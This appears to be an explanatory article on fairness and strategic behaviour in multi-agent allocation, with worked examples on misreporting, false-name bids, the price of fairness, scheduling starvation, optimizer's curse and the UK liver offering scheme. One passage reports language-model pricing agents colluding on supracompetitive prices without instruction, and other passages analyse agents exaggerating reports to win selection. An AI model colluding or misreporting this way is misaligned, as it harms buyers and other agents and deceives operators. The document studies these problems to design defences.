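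An obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well. This reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration is barely penalised but can gain an agent the full benefit of selection. If selection is worth 0.04 and the accuracy score has a weight of 1, an agent gains from any exaggeration of less than 0.2 that gets it selected.

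Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the value of selection from each agent's reward, so that only accuracy paid. They tested this with and without an added VCG-style charge, and gave the agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of every possible report:

| Reward | Average distortion | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selection plus accuracy | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Accuracy only | 0.007 | 2.1% |
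| Accuracy plus VCG-style charge | 0.014 | 0.8% |

The simpler correction also produced the ideal selection more often, in 92.5% of cases compared with 85.5% for the VCG-style charge. The VCG-style charge is therefore not clearly worth the extra complexity in this setting, although Zhou and colleagues found that it imposes a larger penalty on lies that change the selection. Both corrections assume that the platform knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent. An agent whose owner earns money elsewhere whenever it is selected would still have a reason to exaggerate.

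### Groups that coordinate their reports

VCG protects against agents that lie separately, but not against groups that coordinate their lies. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which two bidders each value their preferred item at 10, the other item at 9, and both together at 18. If they are honest, each gets its preferred item and pays 8, for a net gain of 2. If each claims to want only its preferred item, their bids no longer compete, so each pays nothing and gains 10.

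In that case only the seller loses, but collusion can also lower the total value. Suppose two small jobs each need one machine and are worth 5 each, while a large job needs both machines and is worth 12. The best outcome is to run the large job, for a total of 12. If both small jobs claim to be worth 12, they run instead, and the true total falls to 10. Neither small job pays anything, because the others' reported total is 12 whether or not it takes part.

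Agents may collude without an explicit agreement. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models that set prices have arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as simpler learning programs had done before them. This happened in markets rather than VCG auctions, but it makes it risky to assume that agents will act separately just because nobody told them to cooperate.

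### One owner with several agents

In the last machine example, a single owner could run both small jobs under different names, without an accomplice. Computer scientists call creating multiple identities a Sybil attack, a term that *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces to a 2002 paper by Douceur. Copying a program is easy, and *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) notes that a new identity costs almost nothing in decentralised systems.

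Extra identities can distort the total even when no agent misreports its utility. Suppose two owners have one agent each, and each agent's utility is the square root of the units it receives. With twelve units, total utility is highest when each agent gets six, at 2 × √6, or about 4.9. If one owner registers three agents, the solver gives each of the four agents three units. That owner now has nine units, and the measured total rises to 4 × √3, or about 6.9.

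The total of 6.9 may be correct if the three agents do separate work for three groups of people. But if they all work on the original job, their owner's utility is √9 = 3 and the other owner's is √3, so the true total has fallen to about 4.7. The other owner can retaliate by registering three agents too. Each owner then has six units again, and the measured total rises to about 8.5, although neither is better off than at the start.

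When a mechanism uses payments, an agent can also use false names to pay less. Yokoo and colleagues describe a bidder who values each of two items at 7 and both at 14. A rival values the pair at 12 but has no use for either item alone. Under one name, the bidder wins both items and pays 12. If it pretends to be two bidders who want one item each, each pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10. They prove that no auction for combinations of items can always achieve the maximum total value and also make it best for every bidder to bid honestly under a single name.

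One important case in which VCG is safe from false names is the sale of identical units when each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In the square-root example, which meets this condition, an owner with one agent would pay √12 − √6, about 1.0, for six units under VCG, and have a net gain of about 1.4. With three agents it would get nine units, but each agent would pay about 0.8, and the owner's net gain would fall to about 0.6. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a related condition that concerns only the other bidders. False names can't help if those bidders' best combined value for a set of items shows diminishing gains. The rival in the two-item auction doesn't meet this condition, because it wants both items or neither.

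When items are useful only together, preventing false-name bids greatly reduces the total utility an auction can guarantee. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000), in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, designed an auction in which bidders never gain by using false names. It doesn't always reach the maximum total, but in simulations it did better than always selling everything as one bundle. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no auction of m items with this protection can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the maximum, which is a fifth for nine items. It also cites evidence that ordinary VCG can achieve a reasonable share of the maximum even when bidders use false names, so an operator may do better to tolerate some of them.

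A registration fee is a simpler defence. In the square-root example without payments, an owner gains about 0.38 from a second agent and less from each further one, so any fee above that amount would stop owners from adding agents just to gain utility. The fee would also discourage owners who need several agents. An operator that can verify ownership can instead treat all of an owner's agents as one.

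### Total and average when the number of agents changes

Operators can also start new agents or shut some down, and total and average utility can then rank outcomes differently. If three agents have utilities of 10, 10 and 1, removing the third raises the average from 7 to 10 but lowers the total from 21 to 20.

An operator that maximises average utility can improve its score by removing an agent whose utility is below average, if the others are unaffected. Repeated removals leave only the agents with the highest utility. An operator that maximises the total can instead improve its score by adding agents, even if each ends up with very little. When n agents with square-root utilities share twelve units equally, the total is √(12n), which grows without limit as n increases. With 1,200 agents the total is 120, but each agent has a hundredth of a unit and a utility of 0.1. In population ethics,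 Derek Parfit called the human version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can have a higher total than a smaller one whose lives are very good.

The resources needed to run agents limit the effect in software. If running each agent uses up 1 unit of utility, the net total is highest with three agents, at 3. The average is still highest with only one.

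When the number of agents can change, the zero point of the utility scale also affects which outcome has the highest total, which it doesn't for a fixed group. Subtracting 2 from everyone's utility turns 10, 10 and 1 into 8, 8 and −1, and removing the third agent then raises the total from 15 to 16 instead of lowering it from 21 to 20. An operator that uses the total to decide how many agents to run must therefore define zero utility, for example as the point where an agent's work is worth exactly what it costs. The average doesn't need a defined zero, because subtracting the same number from every agent's utility lowers all the averages equally.

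When agents act on people's behalf, counting agents is usually a mistake, whether the objective is total or average utility. If the third agent was booking a scan for a patient, shutting it down raises the average only because the calculation no longer includes the patient, who still needs the scan. An operator can avoid this error by listing the people it serves and counting one utility for each person, however many agents they have, even if they have none. As long as that list stays the same, the total and the average again favour the same outcome.

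## How a maximised total leaves some agents with nothing

Maximising total utility can leave an agent with nothing even when utilities are comparable, every report is honest and the list of agents is fixed. This happened to B in the computing-time example.

### Constant, diminishing and rising returns

With constant returns, the size of the gap between agents doesn't affect the allocation. Each unit of time is worth 3 to A, so B would still get nothing if a unit were worth 2.99 to B instead of 1.

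When utilities are only estimates, maximising their total can leave an agent with nothing because of a difference smaller than the likely error. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) uses the example of a bank that decides how much to lend to each applicant. In one version, an applicant's utility is the size of the loan multiplied by the predicted probability of repayment. To maximise total utility on a limited budget, the bank would grant requests in order of that probability, highest first. An applicant with a predicted 94% chance of repaying could get nothing because others had 95%, although few prediction models are accurate to one percentage point.

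Diminishing returns usually spread resources out, as they did in the link-pricing example, but the shares can still be very unequal. If A's utility is 3√x and B's is √y, total utility is highest when A gets 10.8 units and B gets 1.2.

Utilities with diminishing returns can still leave B with nothing. If A's utility is 30 log(1 + x) and B's is log(1 + y), extra time is worth most to B when B has none, and even then it is worth only 1 per unit. It is worth about 2.3 per unit to A even when A has all twelve units, so maximising the total gives A everything.

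With increasing returns, maximising total utility can give one agent everything and an identical agent nothing. If two agents share 12 units and each gets a utility of x² from x units, an even split gives a total of 36 + 36 = 72, while giving all 12 units to one agent gives 144. The total is the same whichever agent receives them, so maximising it doesn't determine which one should.

The agents that lose out are often those that need more resources than others for the same benefit. In Hall and colleagues' wireless simulation, a server divides its transmitting power among three video streams. Maximising the total frame rate gives all the power to the streams that use it most efficiently and none to the others, even though a viewer with a poor signal may have done nothing to cause it. The Nash product gives each stream equal power, and max-min aims for equal frame rates, however much power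 the weakest connection needs.

### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the maximum total lost by using a fairer rule. For A and B, maximising the Nash product gives a total of 24 instead of 36, a loss of one third. Max-min gives a total of 18, a loss of one half.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced the term in 2011 and worked out how high the price can be. Their main result assumes that every agent has the same maximum achievable utility. It also assumes that the set of achievable utilities is compact and convex. Convexity means that if two outcomes are achievable, so is any blend of them, which holds when agents can split resources or draw lots. For n agents, the price is then at most

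- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness (Nash welfare)
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min.

In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) lowered the first bound where it was too high. For two agents, it falls from 8.6% to 6.7%. The table gives the exact worst cases.

| Agents | Proportional fairness | Max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
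| 100 | 81% | 96% |

A network of two links in series, each with a capacity of 1, reaches the 25% figure for four agents. Each link carries one short flow, and two long flows use both links. The total is highest, at 2, when each short flow gets a whole link and the long flows get nothing. Proportional fairness gives ½ to each short flow and ¼ to each long one, for a total of 1.5. The total falls because a long flow takes up capacity on both links but counts only once.

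These bounds assume equal maximum utilities, so they don't apply to A and B, whose maxima are 36 and 12. Rescaling both maxima to 1 would satisfy the assumption, but every full division of the time would then give the same total utility, so none would involve a loss. Bertsimas and colleagues give separate bounds for unequal maxima, which in this case limit the loss in total utility to about 45% for proportional fairness and 41% for max-min fairness.

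The price of max-min for A and B is 50%, which is above the second of these bounds because Bertsimas and colleagues use a different max-min rule. Theirs compares each agent's utility with that agent's own maximum. Under their rule, A and B would each get half of their maximum, 18 and 6, at a price of a third. Whether the bound applies to a system therefore depends on which version of max-min the system uses.

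The share of total utility lost to a fair division, known as the price of fairness, tends to rise as the agents' maximum utilities move further apart. Cao and colleagues show that the loss is greatest when one agent has a very high maximum and the others have very low ones. If a unit of time is worth M to A and 1 to B, maximising the Nash product still splits the time evenly, so less than half the total is lost however large M is. Under max-min on the raw utilities, the loss can approach 100%. At M = 99, A gets only 0.12 of the twelve units, and 98% of the total is lost.

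Without convexity, the share of total utility lost to fairness can approach 100%, even for two identical agents. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a resource worth 1 to an agent who has all of it but almost nothing to either agent if they split it. A fair rule that must choose a single division splits the resource and loses nearly all of its value. Tossing a coin for the whole resource, or taking turns, would give each agent an average of ½ without reducing the total.

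These are worst cases, and a fairer rule can reduce total utility by much less. Hall and colleagues simulated households that drew power from a shared grid and had their own batteries. The total cost was 4% higher under the Nash rule than under the utilitarian sum, and 13% higher under max-min. Using a fairer objective during training can even raise total utility, as it did in the CleanUp game.

The price of fairness also compares a fair allocation with the maximum total, which may not be achievable in practice. Bertsimas and colleagues point to US air traffic, where delays cost airlines an estimated $10 billion in a year. Researchers had proposed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost, but almost none came into use, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off than before. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, raise a similar concern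 about voluntary schemes, such as one that shifts household electricity use to off-peak hours. People who bear an unfair share of the inconvenience may drop out, which makes the scheme less efficient for everyone else.

### Between the total and the worst-off agent

A designer doesn't have to choose one of the three rules. The alpha-fair family, which Bertsimas and colleagues credit to Mo and Walrand (2000), has a single setting, α, which can be zero or any positive number. The designer maximises

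u₁^(1−α)/(1 − α) + u₂^(1−α)/(1 − α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1 − α)

or, when α = 1, the sum of the logarithms. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary total, and as α grows without limit the result approaches max-min.

The value of α determines how much priority a worse-off agent gets. A small gain to an agent with utility u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If B has half of A's utility, a small gain to B counts twice as much as the same gain to A when α = 1, and four times as much when α = 2.

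| α | Units to A, B | Utilities of A, B | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total) | 12, 0 | 36, 0 | 36 | 0% |
| ½ | 9, 3 | 27, 3 | 30 | 17% |
| 1 (Nash) | 6, 6 | 18, 6 | 24 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.4, 7.6 | 13.2, 7.6 | 20.8 | 42% |
| No limit (max-min) | 3, 9 | 9, 9 | 18 | 50% |

The hard part is choosing α. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, a review of fairness in electricity grids, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain that it is unclear what value to use or how much changing it will alter the allocation. A table like the one above shows the effect of changing α for a particular system. Which value to use depends on how much total utility the owners are willing to give up, and they will find it easier to discuss that as a percentage than as a value of α.

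Whether a sum of logarithms is utilitarian depends on what the logarithms represent. In the earlier link-pricing example, A's utility was 3 log x and B's was log y. If those formulas measure the agents' benefit, then dividing the link into 9 and 3 maximises total utility, and the price of fairness is zero. But if each agent's benefit is proportional to its data rate, as it might be for a firm that earns a fixed amount per gigabyte, the designer has added the logarithms to make the division fairer, and this lowers the total benefit.

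Diminishing returns and priority for the worse off are different ideas, but they can look identical in code, and a designer who confuses them may make the same correction twice. Chen and Hooker treat the utility function and the social welfare function as separate choices, and suggest that a loan may bring more benefit to an applicant who is less well off. A bank that included this extra benefit in the utilities, and then chose a welfare function that favoured poorer applicants for the same reason, would be counting it twice. There can be good reasons to do both, but the designer should be able to give a reason for each.

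### Jobs that never run

In scheduling, each agent's loss is usually the time its job waits. If a ten-hour job and a one-hour job arrive together, running the long job first makes the short one wait ten hours, while running the short job first makes the long one wait only one hour. Running jobs in order from shortest to longest minimises total waiting time when all the jobs are there at the start.

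If another one-hour job arrives every hour, the machine always has a shorter job to run, so the ten-hour job never starts. Computer scientists call this starvation. Starving the long job keeps total waiting time lower. Running it would create a permanent queue of ten short jobs, adding ten hours of waiting every hour, whereas leaving it in the queue adds only one.

This example works only if the machine has no spare capacity. If a one-hour job arrived every two hours, the long job could run every other hour and finish in about twenty hours. In 2001, Nikhil Bansal and Mor Harchol-Balter studied the more general case in which jobs arrive at random. They compared two policies. The first always runs the job with the least work remaining, which minimises average time in the system, and the second shares the machine equally among all the jobs present. When the machine is busy no more than half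 the time, jobs of every size finish at least as soon on average under the first policy.

At higher loads, some large jobs can do worse than under equal sharing, but Bansal and Harchol-Balter found the effect small for typical computer workloads, in which a few very large jobs make up much of the work. Equal sharing also slows large jobs down, because every small job that arrives takes part of the machine. Their results are averages, so they don't rule out a long wait for a particular job. An operator who expects periods of full load still needs a safeguard, such as raising a job's priority as it waits.

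Pollux, a scheduler that Aurick Qiao and colleagues presented in 2021 for clusters that train neural networks, makes the trade-off a setting. For each job, it estimates the speedup, meaning how fast the job would progress with a proposed set of processors compared with an equal share of the cluster. It then looks for the allocation with the highest power mean of the speedups s₁, …, sₙ:

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

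At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average of the speedups, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest speedup. It ranks allocations in the same order as the alpha-fair family, with p = 1 − α. Suppose one allocation gives two jobs speedups of 3 and 0.25, and another gives them 1.3 and 1. At p = 1 the first is better, at 1.63 against 1.15. At p = −1, the value Qiao and colleagues recommend as a compromise, the second is better, at 1.13 against 0.46.

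In experiments, Pollux reduced average completion time by 37–50% compared with leading schedulers. Much of this came from adjusting each job's training settings to suit the processors it received, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of fairness. It still shows that a scheduler can give up some of the average speedup and finish jobs much sooner than its competitors.

The same problem arises for services that run language models, where nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model to predict which answers will be shorter and serves those first, which cut delays in a chatbot service by a factor of 2.8. To prevent starvation, the scheduler promotes requests that have waited too long.

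*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that shares its capacity fairly among customers rather than among individual requests. The server counts the tokens, or pieces of text, that it has processed for each customer and next serves the waiting customer with the lowest count. This limits how much more service one busy customer can get than another, but it doesn't account for how much the service is worth to each of them, so a customer with an urgent question gets no more priority than one running a large batch overnight.

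### Solar panels on a crowded grid

Local power grids can't always accept all the electricity rooftop panels produce, so the operator has to limit, or curtail, some homes' output. De Carvalho and colleagues explain that homes far from the substation tend to lose more because of the physics of the grid. Hall and colleagues compare three rules: minimise the total curtailment, minimise the largest curtailment of any home, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of what each home may generate.

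The differences show up even with two homes. Suppose a near home and a far home can each generate 10 kilowatts, but a kilowatt from the far home uses twice as much of the grid's safety margin. The near home's output plus twice the far home's must not exceed 18 kilowatts.

| Rule | Near home | Far home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total curtailment | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Largest sum of logarithms | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
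| Smallest maximum curtailment | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The first rule puts the whole burden on the far home. The logarithmic rule lowers the total by less than 4% but helps the far home only a little, while the third rule equalises the homes but lowers the total by 14%. If the limit fell from 18 to 10, the first rule would shut off the far home's panels. The logarithmic rule would still allow it 2.5 kilowatts, because that rule never reduces any home to zero.

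Each rule has a justification. Hall and colleagues note that some laws require operators to waste as little renewable energy as possible, while others require equal access to the grid. The choice of rule also affects investment, since few people will buy panels if they expect the operator to keep switching them off. A fairer rule also leaves some people worse off. In this example, the near home gives up 4 kilowatts under the third rule so that the far home can gain 2.

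Equal curtailment can be harsh on homes with small systems. A 2-kilowatt cut removes a fifth of a 10-kilowatt system's output but two thirds of a 3-kilowatt system's. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* instead recommends the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which moves every home the same fraction of the way from a guaranteed minimum to the best outcome it could get. The paper shows that several existing schemes are versions of this rule that define the minimum and the best outcome differently.

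The result depends on how each home's best is defined. If it is what the panels can produce, both homes have a best of 10 kilowatts, and each gets 6. If it is what the grid would accept from a home that had the grid to itself, the near home's best is 10 and the far home's is 9, so they get about 6.4 and 5.8. The second definition lowers the far home's entitlement to reflect part of the disadvantage of its location.

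### More resources, and a worse result for one agent

Under the utilitarian rule, an upgrade can leave some agents worse off than before. This violates what economists call resource monotonicity, the property that added resources leave every agent at least as well off.

Suppose each of agent A's tasks needs one unit of memory and two processors, while each of agent B's needs two units of memory and one processor. Utility is the number of tasks an agent can run. With 12 units of memory and 12 processors, total utility is highest when each agent runs four tasks. The operator then adds 12 processors.

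| Rule | Tasks of A, B before | Tasks of A, B after |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4, 4 | 12, 0 |
| Nash product | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Max-min | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Only memory is now in short supply, and each of B's tasks needs twice as much as one of A's. Maximising the sum therefore means giving all the memory to A. The upgrade raises the total from 8 to 12 but leaves B with nothing, so B's owner has a reason to oppose it. Using max-min instead protects B, but then the new processors bring no benefit.

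The reversal can also happen with a single resource if an agent has rising returns. Suppose x units are worth x² to A and 4x to B. The highest total from three units is 12, which requires giving them all to B, but the highest total from five units is 25, which requires giving them all to A. But if all agents have diminishing returns from one divisible resource, maximising the total never reduces an agent's share when the supply grows.

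*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* warns that a Nash rule could reduce a home's allowance after a grid expansion meant to help it, which would discourage people from investing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule prevents this for a home whose maximum output rises while everyone else's stays the same, but it doesn't protect the other homes. In the memory example, the new processors double the most tasks A could run alone, from 6 to 12, and leave B's maximum at 6. The rule then gives A six tasks and B three, as the Nash product does.

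### Floors and weights

The simplest fix is to guarantee each agent a minimum, or floor, and maximise the total with whatever is left. If B must have at least three units, A gets nine and the total is 30. Each guaranteed unit lowers the total by 2, so the owners can see exactly how much they give up. The floors together must fit within the available resources, which may be difficult after a machine fails.

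A system can also set a floor by guaranteeing each agent a share of the decisions. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly pick one option for everyone and learn from the results. Under its rule, each of N agents controls 1/N of the probability of selection, all of which goes to that agent's favourite option. Each agent's expected utility is then at least 1/N of the best it could achieve. If two agents want one option and a third wants another, maximising the total always picks the majority's choice, whereas this rule picks the other option a third of the time.

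This guarantee rules out compromises. Suppose three agents each have a different favourite option, worth 1 to that agent and nothing to the others, and a fourth option is worth 0.9 to all three. Under equal control, each agent's expected utility is a third, whereas the fourth option would give each of them 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they regard having a say as valuable in itself. They report that the losses were minimal in their experiments, but a designer whose agents often share a good second choice should be more cautious.

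With constant returns, changing the fixed weights on agents' utilities only changes which agents get nothing, as the weight of 4 on B's utility did earlier.

Another approach attaches the weights to ranks instead of agents, so that whoever is worst off gets the largest weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses such a rule, the generalised Gini welfare function. For two agents, this is the same as the mixture of average and minimum described earlier, so as the weight on the worse-off agent increases, the division between A and B switches directly from giving A everything to the max-min division. The alpha-fair family moves between these extremes gradually, which makes it easier to adjust when returns are constant.

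Designers can also weight fairness against efficiency. In a method by Nikolić and colleagues, designed for thousands of agents, each agent chooses from its own list of acceptable plans, such as times to run household appliances. The agents jointly minimise a mixture of system inefficiency, average discomfort and the unevenness of the discomfort, with adjustable weights on each. They exchange little more information than they would need for efficiency alone. De Carvalho and colleagues describe a blunter alternative, in which the system maximises the total until inequality passes a threshold, then switches to a fairer rule.

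### Keeping accounts over time

A system that allocates resources every day can make up for an unequal day on later days, but it needs a record of what each agent has received. Siddique and colleagues show that policies can be fairer when they take account of past rewards as well as the current situation, and when they randomise.

Hall and colleagues illustrate the value of a record with a simulated bus operator that has four spare buses to divide between a city and a suburb. The utility of each area is the waiting time that its travellers save. Demand in the city varies from day to day. Maximising the total sends more of the spare buses to the city, where demand is higher. Three ways of applying max-min over a week gave different results:

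- Equalising the savings each day kept the areas level, but both ended the week with smaller savings than under the other methods.
- Equalising the expected savings worked in a typical week but left a large gap when city demand was high every day.
- Tracking the savings so far and compensating the area that was behind kept the final gap small in both kinds of week.

A plan to compensate an agent later can fail if the system keeps replanning. Many controllers plan several hours ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again. In Hall and colleagues' energy simulation, a max-min plan gave one household no grid power in the first hours and made up for it afterwards. If each new plan also puts that household last at the start, the compensation may never arrive. When they reduced the capacity of one power line in another test, the max-min plans spread the burden across all households,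 but in operation the worst-affected household fared even worse than when the system maximised the total. An operator should therefore measure fairness by what agents have received, and use that record in making the next plan.

The designer must also choose how far back the record goes. If it never expires, an agent that was idle for a year could return and claim everything. Sheng and colleagues avoid this by raising a returning customer's count to the lowest among active customers, so customers cannot save up unused service.

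### Optimising equality alone

The opposite mistake is to minimise an index of inequality such as the Gini coefficient, which can lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone. In the two-home example, it would mean limiting both homes to 3 kilowatts rather than giving them 10 and 4. Jain's index, which is common in network engineering, has the same flaw, so an operator who optimised either index could curtail everyone's panels for no reason.

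Combining the index with the average avoids this, for example by multiplying the average utility by one minus the Gini coefficient. For two agents, the result equals three quarters of the lower utility plus a quarter of the higher one, so it rises whenever either agent gains. Utilities of 10 and 4 score 5.5, while limiting both homes to 3 scores 3. The equal division of 6 and 6 scores highest, at 6, because the far home gains from the near home's loss.

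## When the number being maximised is not welfare

The remedies for starved agents take the utilities as given, but in a working system those numbers come from a forecast or a formula, and the solver maximises their total. Even when every agent reports honestly, that total can differ from actual welfare because the estimates are wrong, the formula omits part of what matters to the people it covers, or the sum omits people whom the system affects.

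### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose ten agents want one machine, which is worth 10 to each of them. The designer estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The solver gives the machine to the agent with the highest estimate, which averages about 13, although the machine is worth only 10 to that agent.

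Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest case, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. In the machine example, the highest estimate averages about 15 with 100 agents and about 16.5 with 1,000.

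If the machine really is worth the same to all ten agents, it doesn't matter which one gets it, and only the forecast is wrong. But suppose an eleventh agent joins, and the designer knows that the machine is worth exactly 11 to it. This agent should get the machine, because it would gain the most. At least one of the ten noisy estimates will exceed 11 about 39 times in 40, so the system almost always gives the machine to an agent that gains less, and records a higher total than if it had chosen correctly.

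The disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because the agent selected is then usually the best one. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected the simulated figures they had reported for this, but the pattern did not change.

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for all agents, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

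m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If m = 10 and τ = 2, and agent A's estimate is 14 with an error of 4 while agent B's is 13 with an error of 1, then A's corrected value is 10.8 and B's is 12.4, so B now ranks first. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn the mean and spread from the estimates.

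When all the errors are equally large, this correction makes the forecast more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged. It also needs the right comparison group. An agent that routes ambulances may have a truly exceptional value, and averaging it with many file-clearing programs would hide that. New agents are also at a disadvantage, because a short record means a large error and a corrected value close to the mean. They may never get a machine, and so never build up the record that would reduce their error. The correction also doesn't remove a mistake that all the estimates share.

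### Five years of survival

Like the IBM arbiter that divided servers, the UK's scheme for offering donated livers allocates a scarce good centrally. It is not a society of software agents, but its failures are unusually well documented. A program calculates a number for each patient, and the patient with the highest number comes first.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the scheme in March 2018. It covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, which make up about half of all donor livers according to the British Liver Trust, a charity. For most adults on the waiting list, the program predicts survival over the next five years with this particular liver and without a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the two predictions. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as gaining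 more life-years from each liver and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

The five-year limit can reverse the ranking of two patients. Suppose an older patient would live one more year without a transplant and ten with one, while a younger patient would live three years without one and 40 with one.

| What the scheme could rank by | Older patient | Younger patient | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
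| Need: years left without a transplant (fewest first) | 1 | 3 | Older |
| Years lived after a transplant | 10 | 40 | Younger |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 9 | 37 | Younger |
| Benefit within five years | 4 | 2 | Older |

Both patients survive all five years with a transplant, so they differ only in their prospects without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, make the same point about the real scheme. Most patient groups are predicted to survive about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so the score mostly measures need. The developers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods.

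Even over five years, survival without a transplant was hard to estimate. Few patients are still waiting after two years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, so there was little evidence beyond that point. The statisticians instead used an estimated survival curve based on other registries and clinical knowledge.

Before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 already waited 172 days on average for a liver transplant, about 40 days more than people over 60, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes modelling by Attia, Webb and colleagues that predicted a higher benefit for some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list than for many younger patients with very severe disease.

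The score also leaves out what waiting is like. One patient told the charities they had waited more than three years and were too ill to work by the second; another had planned suicide. They asked for quality of life to count. Counting it would favour patients whose illness is hard to bear but slow to kill, but Narayanan and colleagues warn that weighting life-years by quality tends to lower the priority of disabled people. A designer could count the misery a transplant would relieve without discounting the years of someone who will still be disabled afterwards, but would have to separate the two deliberately.

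### A tumour that improved the forecast

The program's handling of cancer was a different kind of fault. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the program now predicted that they would live longer without a transplant. For a small tumour, predicted survival without a transplant roughly doubled.

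In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers under the score. They were 58% more likely to die waiting or be removed from the list because they had deteriorated than patients with chronic liver disease alone.

The program used two statistical models, one fitted to 3,859 patients without cancer and the other to 660 patients with it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. If so, each model could look reasonable alone, and the absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

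*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) is a reply in the same journal by four transplant doctors from Leeds and London. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The risk of recurrence is a good reason to give some cancer patients lower priority. But it should reduce predicted survival after a transplant, whereas the fault Attia and colleagues found was in predicted survival without one.

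### What officials replied and what changed

Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the scheme must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. Her argument supports ranking patients by need better than it supports a score described as benefit. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society and a co-author of the reply in *The Lancet*, said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. This is true whenever supply is fixed, so it also applies to the change made in 2018.

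A consultant told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score and 285 through other routes. This disproves the consultant's claim, but it doesn't show whether younger patients had an equal chance, because the figures don't include how many were waiting or for how long.

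The scheme also had benefits, at least in its first two years. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell, with no harm to survival after transplantation. Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12% from year to year. The pandemic fell within those years, so the range is hard to attribute to the score.

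Officials had set up a group in November 2019 to examine the effect of updating the estimates, after concerns about how few offers went to cancer patients. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 officials also set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models. Neither change removed the five-year limit. In April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the correction for cancer had worked.

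A formal review followed. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease often diagnosed before 40, lists the main recommendations in *NLOS*, its response to a draft of the review's report. Under these recommendations, age would no longer enter the score unadjusted, and scoring would be based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond the standard severity score. Some diagnoses would earn standard extra points, and patients would have an appeals process and a tool for calculating their own scores.

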